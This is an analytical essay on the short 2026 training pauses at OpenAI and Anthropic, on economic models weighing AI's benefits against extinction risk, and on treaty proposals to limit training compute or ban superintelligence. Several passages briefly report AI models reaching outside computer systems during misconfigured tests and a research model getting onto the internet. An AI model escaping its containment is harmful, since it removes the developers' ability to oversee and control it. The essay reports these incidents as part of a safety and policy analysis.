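GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI added monitoring and stricter filters in response. But about seven weeks after it cancelled one model for being unreliable, the company released another that was better at helping to build its successors.

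Cancelling GPT-6.1 may have cost OpenAI revenue. At the end of November, its sales were about $1 billion a month below its internal target. If the target assumed an October release, the cancellation could explain some of the gap. But the target may have been too optimistic, and sales stayed flat even after GPT-6.2 came out.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had once promised, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The essay compares this promise to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Such a promise is useful only if the company can't abandon it once keeping it becomes expensive.

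In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, up from about $4 billion when it made the promise, so a long halt would have cost its owners far more than it would have then.

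Anthropic later paused some work anyway, after its models reached computer systems outside the company during misconfigured tests. It suspended certain cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. In a post of 31 August, it said the pause in these environments had lasted several weeks.

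Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, the longest delay of the year. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as saying the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, that was a real sacrifice. But Anthropic had already finished training the model, so the delay is weak evidence of whether the company would stop building new ones.

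### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it had delayed pre-training a new base model (the model that later stages of training refine) for more than a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company wanted stronger protection against theft of its intellectual property and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

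In the same filing, Anthropic warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. It also said, according to Yeni Şafak, that its safety work might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Companies use a prospectus to list many risks they don't expect to happen, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't establish that the delay had harmed Anthropic's business.

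We can estimate what a delay might cost, though. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose a new model would raise that by 10 per cent, and its launch slips by six weeks:

delayed revenue = $1.3 billion × 10% × 6 ≈ $0.8 billion

This is less than a week's revenue, and some of it may only be delayed. The cost would be much higher if customers switched to a rival's better model and didn't come back.

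On 30 November, Amodei announced a six-week delay that moved pre-training of Anthropic's next model from November to January. He said it wasn't a response to any incident. Tech Trenches suggests this is the delay that investors had read about in October. That seems likely, since both accounts describe a recent decision to put off pre-training by more than a month to protect the weights, though Amodei also gave alignment as a reason.

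Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic could be liable for a false statement in its prospectus, so it probably did delay something, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have been ready to start in November anyway.

Some of the other sacrifices are easier to believe. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens who had already moved, mostly from teams that train and run its models. Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

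None of this reduced Anthropic's product range. Rojas notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the delay affects only an unreleased generation of models. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it sold shares to the public.

### The calls to slow down together

Leaders and staff at both companies also asked for a slowdown that would cover their rivals. In August Altman called for industry-wide safety standards. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from the laboratories' employees to the US government, asked only for the means to slow down, which is much less than a halt.

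Amodei published the first part of "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. According to Hindustan Times, his reasons were AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the summer's security incidents. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models as its own employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also proposed American regulation and an international system that included China. Until there were laws, he wanted the laboratories to cooperate voluntarily, with a waiver from the US government so that their discussions didn't break competition law.

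The US government was not persuaded. President Trump said the next day that "whoever wins AI wins". His former adviser David Sacks said that if Anthropic and OpenAI believed in slowing down, they should do it themselves. His argument leaves out their main reason for wanting rivals to slow down too.

AI shares fell sharply after the essay, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Anthropic's expected value also fell, from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, but Saini and Wang (2026) date this to late October, after the company had shown investors some of its financial results. The fall may therefore not have been a response to Anthropic's caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent when Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise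 doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but they evidently didn't see it as a disaster.

Hindustan Times argues that slower progress would barely affect Anthropic's revenue, because its models are already clever enough for most business customers. A pause could even help Anthropic, it adds, if the makers of cheaper open models had to slow down too. Anthropic claims that new models drive its revenue. Both can be true if customers who are happy with Claude leave only when a rival offers something better. In that case, Anthropic would lose much more revenue by slowing down alone than by slowing down along with its rivals.

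### Opus 5.5 and Altman's reason for waiting

Ten days after calling for a slower pace, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Saini and Wang, it was trying to keep up with OpenAI after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. According to Dagens PS, the company explained that its call was about models that can fully automate AI research. Anthropic expected that developers could soon train such models and thought existing safeguards wouldn't be enough for them, but it didn't consider Opus 5.5 to be one of those models.

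This explanation fits the essay, where the main worry was AI's role in building AI. The weakness is that automation increases gradually. Anthropic's staff already use Claude to write most of their code, so each new version can help build its successor without being able to do the whole job. If only full automation counts, a company could release a long series of models that each bring it closer to that point without breaking its own rule.

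On 12 September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because, "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment". Saini and Wang report that he also called even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable".

His decision is weak evidence of restraint. Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI had already indicated it probably wouldn't be ready to list until the next year. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI also wanted to wait and see how the market received Anthropic. By November OpenAI was raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so delaying the listing didn't mean giving up investors' money.

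### Why were the pauses so short?

The table compares the halts and delays with the next major model that each company released.

| What the company stopped or held back | For how long | Next major release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
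| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Opus 5.5, 22 September |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | No new base model by early December |

Each company released a model while the other was holding back. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September halt began, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the month when Anthropic had planned to start pre-training. Anthropic may not have known about OpenAI's halt when it launched Opus 5.5, but the timing supports the companies' complaint that when one laboratory stops alone, the others continue.

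Perhaps companies that depend on sales can sustain a short pause but not a lasting halt. All the training halts that ended did so within weeks, customers kept access to products throughout, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop before it faced a long halt. OpenAI's August halt also looks too short in hindsight. The company restarted its largest run after setting security standards it considered high enough, and 23 days later a research model got onto the internet. This doesn't prove that OpenAI hurried because of its sales, since engineers with plenty of time also miss errors, but it does show that a company can be wrong when it judges that resuming is safe.

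The pauses may instead have lasted about as long as the repairs took. OpenAI resumed work in stages, keeping some experiments on hold after the rest had restarted. In September it spent 11 days checking and fixing its defences. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 outright, which a company that cared only about its schedule would be unlikely to do. Isolating research computers or protecting model weights could also plausibly take weeks.

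No company could plausibly learn to control an AI system much more capable than people within weeks. OpenAI calls keeping such systems aligned a challenge for the whole field, and as of 1 October nobody there had claimed to have solved it. Both companies paused to fix problems they could repair quickly, then resumed work with the alignment problem still open. The repairs therefore explain when each pause ended, but not why neither company stopped for longer.

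Money isn't the only possible explanation for the short pauses either. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it and thinks developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If he means this, Anthropic would have kept its 2026 pauses short even with no sales to protect. Because the company doesn't want a lasting halt, we can't learn from its short pauses whether it could survive one.

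Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the pauses were far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a delay of several years would use up all of it. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would have the country resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

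Nobody tried anything like stopping every laboratory at once in 2026, so the year's events don't show how customers and investors would respond. Both companies also had more than $100 billion in reserve, and a company short of money might have found even 11 days difficult.

January could be a harder test. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei has said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". By then Anthropic will have public shareholders and tens of billions of dollars in compute bills due over the following months, and its rivals may have released newer models.

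## Do the benefits of AI products justify continuing towards general AI?

Amodei rejects a halt partly because he expects AI to do great good. As Häggström recalls in *Full speed ahead!*, Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. If Amodei is right, a halt would also have victims, because some people would die or stay poor waiting for that progress.

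### The case for continuing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has spent much of his career warning about human extinction, so his recent defence of moving quickly shocked Häggström. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, delaying it by six weeks would lead to about 7 million more deaths. The actual number would be lower, because superintelligence would not prevent every death and new treatments take time to reach patients.

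Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient today, but without it the disease soon will. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence then raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

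This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The poor would also gain from faster economic growth. Incomes double in 35 years at 2 per cent annual growth, but in about seven at 10 per cent, which some economists think AI could make possible. Cheaper energy would help too, since it lowers the cost of almost everything else. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so a policy that gave them priority would favour moving faster.

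He also considers how long to wait for AI to become safer. In his basic model, people keep dying at today's rate during the wait, while safety research cuts the risk of a fatal launch by a fixed percentage each year. Solving his equation for the best moment gives:

launch when risk = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the current yearly death rate (2.5 per cent), *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (0.07 per cent), and *r* is the rate at which research lowers the risk. If the risk is already below this level, waiting isn't worthwhile.

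| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

In the first row, safety research reduces the risk so slowly that launching at once is the best choice, even with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's fuller models allow for people who dislike risk or care less about distant years. These changes mostly lengthen the wait before launch, but rarely by decades.

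His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build general AI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most from the real system. This assumes researchers can study it safely, but the security incidents of 2026 happened during tests and research, so some of the danger may come before launch.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so progress would be more sudden afterwards.

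Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised Bostrom's paper under a heading that ended "so we should go for it", but Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Counting only the added benefit

The good that AI products already do is a weak reason to build more general ones, because most of it would survive a halt. Google's cooling controller would go on saving electricity if every laboratory stopped training frontier models tomorrow, and AlphaFold would go on predicting protein structures. To judge the next step, we should count only what it adds:

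added benefit = benefit with the more general system − benefit available without it

Suppose a future general model could cut cooling energy by 45 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the present controller. On the earlier assumptions, Google's yearly saving would rise from about 71,000 MWh to 80,000 MWh. Only the extra 9,000 MWh, worth less than $1 million, would count in favour of building the general model.

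The benefits of AI products would also keep growing if work towards general AI stopped. Companies are still learning to use the models they have, and engineers could keep making new narrow tools.

Supporters of general AI can reply that the largest benefits of AI don't exist yet and may depend on general AI. Nobody has built a narrow tool that cures ageing, and it may be impossible because ageing involves so many different parts of biology. The more general AlphaEvolve outperformed the specialised AlphaTensor, which offers some support for this view. Past models have been useful, which is also a reason to expect the next ones to be. But supporters still have to estimate how much benefit general AI would add, and can't use the benefits of existing products in place of that estimate.

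Bostrom concedes that better medicine from less advanced AI would change his answer. Suppose people were confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent in five years' time. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then cost about as many lives as waiting 9.5 years does now:

5 years at today's rate + 45 years at a tenth of it = 9.5 years

The more narrow AI achieves in medicine, the weaker the case for hurrying towards general AI. Bostrom doubts that systems short of general AI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. That is a fair point, but trials would also delay treatments discovered by general AI, and in his basic model death rates fall as soon as general AI is launched successfully.

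### How large are the benefits so far?

Studies disagree on whether AI makes individual workers more productive. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support staff and found that those with an AI assistant solved about 15 per cent more problems per hour. The least experienced gained the most. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

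METR wrote in early 2026 that newer tools were probably speeding programmers up, but it could no longer measure the effect reliably, partly because many programmers didn't want to work without AI. The earlier slowdown is a poor guide to current tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

Studies of whole workplaces have found smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in jobs where chatbots should be useful. Users saved about 3 per cent of their time on average, and the study found no significant effect on earnings or hours. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives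 expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years.

The effect on profits also looked modest in McKinsey's 2025 survey. Only 39 per cent of respondents said AI had affected their company's operating profit, and most of those put its contribution below 5 per cent.

A large gain on one task can be a small gain overall, as with Gemini's faster kernel. Companies may also need years to reorganise around a new technology. Anthropic's customers paid it about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so many of them evidently find its products useful, though some may be experimenting or overestimating the benefit.

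### How much risk is greater wealth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones stresses that he made up the risk figure for illustration.

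Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

1% × value of a year of life < 10% × a year's consumption

At present the left side is 6 per cent of a year's consumption, so people should start. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

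How long people should use AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. If every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, they should use it for 40 years, which would multiply their consumption by 55 but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling improves life only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57 per cent more consumption and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, they shouldn't start in either case.

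On the second assumption, money can improve a life only up to a limit. If a year of an average American's life now has a value of 6, a year with infinite consumption has a value of only 7.

Longer lives don't lose value in the same way. In Jones's second model, people choose once whether to adopt AI, which carries a single risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

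| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lifespans of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is worth almost as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Each doubling is worth half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Each doubling is worth a quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, longer lives justify far more risk than unlimited wealth does. An AI that kills everyone and an AI that cures cancer both change people's chances of survival, so Jones can compare them directly.

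But the high limits in the last column depend on general AI being the only way to lengthen lives. If narrow medical tools could double lifespans without it, Jones's formula would lower the limit in the middle row from 29 per cent to about 4 per cent, because general AI would then add only wealth. If narrow tools achieved half the fall in death rates, the limit would be about 18 per cent. So someone who uses Jones's paper to defend general AI needs to show that the medical benefits require it.

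The model also includes only two options, adopting AI now or never adopting it, and leaves out waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's work to include safety progress during a pause. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### When should a useful technology spread slowly?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly the economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half the industries that have switched can't switch back. In each of those industries,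 the damage is between one and five times what the new technology produces.

Waiting is useful because people learn from the absence of a disaster. After 20 years without one, the estimated chance that it will ever happen falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The industries where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore adopt the new technology first. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, it should take about 40 years to spread to every industry.

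If the technology improves 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster improvement calls for slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little, while a disaster could destroy much more.

The result depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. If people don't know how large the damage would be, even a small chance of severe damage justifies a longer wait. Adopting sooner could also be best if regulators could prevent the harmful uses.

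Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however widely they use the technology. People might instead need to try it in a few industries to find the problems. A more serious difficulty for AI is that their economic model assumes the danger never changes, so each year without a disaster is reassuring. But laboratories replace their AI models every few months, and a new one may be dangerous in ways the old one wasn't, like the next rung of Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder. Ten years without a disaster from today's AI would therefore be weaker evidence about the safety of a much more capable system.

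Acemoglu and Lensman's paper is about using a technology, so it doesn't directly settle whether laboratories should develop the next one. It does support treating some uses differently from others. Cooling plants are a sensible place to use AI early, since operators can usually switch back to the old controls. For industries where misuse could do the most harm, they suggest banning the technology until the risk is low enough. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage.

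### Do future generations change the answer?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He writes in a preface to the online version that he had planned to analyse the timing without this restriction, but set the work aside and might never do it.

The omission matters a great deal, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. If humanity's survival is all that counts, delay is harmful only because something else, such as an engineered pandemic, might cause extinction first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against each other and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be rational.

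Suppose AI's risk starts at 20 per cent, safety research cuts it by 10 per cent a year, and the other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. The best policy is then to wait about 29 years, until AI's risk is just under 1 per cent. With the same starting risk and safety progress, Bostrom's basic model gives a wait of eight months and a launch when the risk is 19 per cent.

Some philosophers would defend Bostrom by saying that people who never exist don't lose anything. Another defence, based on Jones's model, is that future people would benefit from longer lives too. When Jones gives the future much more weight and assumes that AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. Without longer lives, it falls towards zero as the future counts for more. But the 90 per cent figure again assumes that the choice is between now and never. If people could get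 the same benefits after waiting 29 years, future generations would lose very little from the delay, while people alive today could die before the benefits arrived. So the disagreement is largely about how much weight to give each group.

### Who has to agree?

Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population has given informed consent. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He also suspects most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a life of 1,000 years.

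One reply is that a halt also affects people who haven't agreed to it. A dying patient might gladly accept the risk of continuing, and a halt would take that choice away. Bostrom adds that people can be wrong about their own interests, for instance by misjudging how risky AI is or how good life after it would be.

These replies show that delay needs justification too, but they don't show that a few companies may decide for everyone. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weak here because a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, and an operation doesn't put the neighbours' lives at risk. A worldwide vote would be very hard to organise, but it would at least count both the patients who want to hurry and the people who would rather wait. If the majority refused, it could reconsider later, though some people whom general AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

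## Can the useful products be kept if work on general AI stops?

If a majority did refuse, governments would still have to decide what to forbid. A ban on all AI would take away cooling controllers and protein models along with the systems people fear, but too many exceptions would let companies keep working on general AI under another name. The main options are to limit training compute, forbid systems with certain properties, forbid superintelligence, or forbid AI that can do AI research.

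### A limit on training compute

MIRI's technical governance team has written the most detailed proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty led by the United States and China. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
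- Nobody may retrain an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP.
- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

Many models already in use exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Companies could keep running these models because the treaty restricts training, and Scher and colleagues want people to keep services such as ChatGPT. A technical body could also exempt activities it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the limit, unless the United States or China objected.

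Enforcement depends on monitoring AI chips. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared building that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a forbidden training run. The draft also protects whistleblowers and lets governments respond to violations with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

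Other proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set training limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that people also disagree about which computing to count. Some would count only pre-training, while others would add later training and the computing needed to run the model.

### A bar on combining three properties

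Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the most acute risks come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. He is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He defines the properties as follows:

- A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if somebody can easily make it do so.
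- It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers didn't train it for, and can learn new ones.
- It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks.

The rules get stricter the more of these properties a system has. Developers could freely train a system with one property, though they might have to show regulators that it was safe before selling it. A system with two would need registration and independent audits. For a system with all three, developers would need approval before training and would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm before release. Nobody could exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use, until governments agreed to lift the cap.

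Aguirre would enforce the caps through the chips, which could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission to run. Developers of systems with all three properties would also have to pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless. Ordinary liability rules could still apply to narrow, weak or passive systems. No company could pay for a catastrophe, and he accepts that liability can't replace regulation for the largest risks.

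### A ban on superintelligence

The shortest proposal is a public statement from October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, which gives the full text in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, also says that AI tools could help solve pressing problems.

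The statement has no list of exemptions, no inspectors and no test for superintelligence. This probably made it easier to sign, since people who disagree about compute limits can still agree on the goal. But a developer can't tell in advance whether the next training run will produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues deal with this by presuming that anyone who exceeds their compute limits without permission is trying to build it.

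### A limit on automating AI research

Governments could instead forbid only models that can do AI research by themselves. Aguirre writes in a note that it would be wise to forbid systems that can "autonomously self-improve", and Anthropic's September 2026 call to slow down covered models that can fully automate AI research. Neither proposal includes a test that an inspector could apply.

One possible rule would ban any model that lets a laboratory's researchers work more than twice as fast as they do without it. But the laboratory would hold most of the evidence, and it would have to train the model before anyone could test it. Scher and colleagues warn that once such a model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones, because the model could find ways to build powerful AI with less compute.

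### How the rules treat five systems

The table applies each rule to Google's cooling controller, AlphaFold, AlphaEvolve, an existing coding agent such as Claude Code, and a new frontier model.

| System | Compute limit (MIRI team's draft) | Three-property rule | Superintelligence ban | Limit on automating AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling controller | Allowed | Allowed, but may need registration | Allowed | Allowed |
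| AlphaFold | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps after a safety review | Allowed | Allowed |
| AlphaEvolve | Allowed, but not for designing AI chips | Disputed | Allowed | Disputed |
| Existing coding agent | Allowed, with limited retraining | Disputed | Allowed | Disputed |
| New frontier model | Banned | Banned above 10²⁷ FLOP, otherwise needs approval | Allowed unless superintelligent | Depends on tests after training |

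A sensible definition can cover a harmless product, such as the cooling controller. The controller runs the plant without waiting for operators and does the job better than they did, so it has strong autonomy and strong intelligence under a literal reading of the definition. It would then need registration and audits, while the 2016 version, which only gave advice, would not. Regulators could avoid this by exempting all very small models.

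Aguirre classes AlphaFold as intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. He puts its training compute at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That may be too low, but AlphaFold 2's chips could have done at most about 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in its eleven days of training. Some newer biology models used much more compute. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a successor trained with the same amount would need an exemption from the MIRI team's treaty. Narrow models can also be dangerous, and Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it could do nothing else.

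AlphaEvolve is harder to classify because the same program can plan delivery routes or speed up AI training. Under the draft treaty, people could keep using it for route planning and mathematics, but not to design more efficient AI chips, because the treaty restricts that work outright. Its 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time might be legal, since the treaty restricts training methods that "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. A hundred such improvements could together amount to a dramatic reduction, so inspectors would have to track the total.

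The dispute over how the three-property rule applies to coding agents is about the word "easily". Claude Code already does long tasks with little supervision and can work on many kinds of software. If regulators also judged that it matched experts across a broad range of work, Anthropic would have to guarantee its safety to keep selling it. Removing the agent features might not lift that requirement, because a customer could easily add them back to the same model. Aguirre's rules might therefore restrict existing products more than the MIRI team's would, even though his compute limit is a thousand times higher.

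A limit on automating research could allow or ban AlphaEvolve and coding agents, depending on how much automation it permits. Neither can run a whole research programme, so a rule that banned only full automation would allow both.

### Algorithms that need less compute each year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year:

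compute needed after *n* years = compute needed now ÷ 3ⁿ

At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take only 10²² FLOP just over four years from now. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in about a week without asking permission.

The draft treaty therefore restricts research on better training methods for general AI, and on training that would work outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for an exception. First, steady progress would eventually make dangerous AI possible on ordinary computers. Second, progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Third, researchers might find a different kind of AI that needs far fewer chips. The treaty's enforcers would interview researchers and place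 auditors in some organisations. This is more feasible than it sounds because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

The treaty permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling. But narrow tools often use methods from general AI research, as AlphaFold did. If researchers stopped improving general methods, people could keep existing tools, but some future ones would arrive later or not at all.

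Aguirre would leave more room for research and lower the cap as algorithms improved. In March 2025, his cap was above the compute used for any existing model. If frontier compute has kept growing fourfold a year, it would have reached the cap by about November 2026, even if it started at a tenth of that level. The cap may therefore already restrict the largest new models, but developers rarely publish the numbers needed to check.

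### When a narrow tool comes from a general model

In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a translation tool with 10²¹ FLOP, using examples written by a general model that was trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre would count the compute for both, so the tool would exceed his cap even though it can only translate.

Without his rule, a developer could copy a forbidden model's abilities into a small model and sell that. But the rule would also restrict harmless tools. He stops counting where a person has significantly changed the material, so companies would argue about how much human editing was enough. The MIRI team's draft counts only the computing that adjusts the tool's own weights, so the same translation tool would need no approval. This protects narrow products better but makes the limit easier to get around.

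A company can also disguise a general model as a narrow product, for instance by instructing a chatbot to discuss only tax. Aguirre calls a system narrow only if its developers designed and trained it for a fixed and limited set of tasks, so the instruction wouldn't make the chatbot narrow. Inspectors enforcing the other rules would also need to examine the underlying model, because anyone who obtained it could delete the instruction.

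### Speeding up the safer technologies

In 2002 Nick Bostrom suggested slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, an approach now called differential technology development. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues identified three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the harm it can do, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. For general AI, examples might be, respectively, tools that show how a model works internally, programs that repair software before attackers find the flaws, and AlphaFold.

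This approach doesn't need an exact definition of general AI. A government could start by paying for more protein models and better software security, without waiting for a treaty. But if companies kept developing general AI as fast as before, the protection might arrive too late. Scher and colleagues think defence alone would fail, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might get the new AI systems first. These are good reasons to slow the dangerous work too, as Bostrom's principle recommends.

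Consistent with this idea, Hassabis said he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold, which he said might have led to a cure for cancer. Nobody can check that claim, and he was describing a choice he no longer had to make. He also didn't say he would have given up on general AI. Still, the head of a leading laboratory evidently thinks that much of AI's medical benefit could have been achieved without releasing chatbots first.

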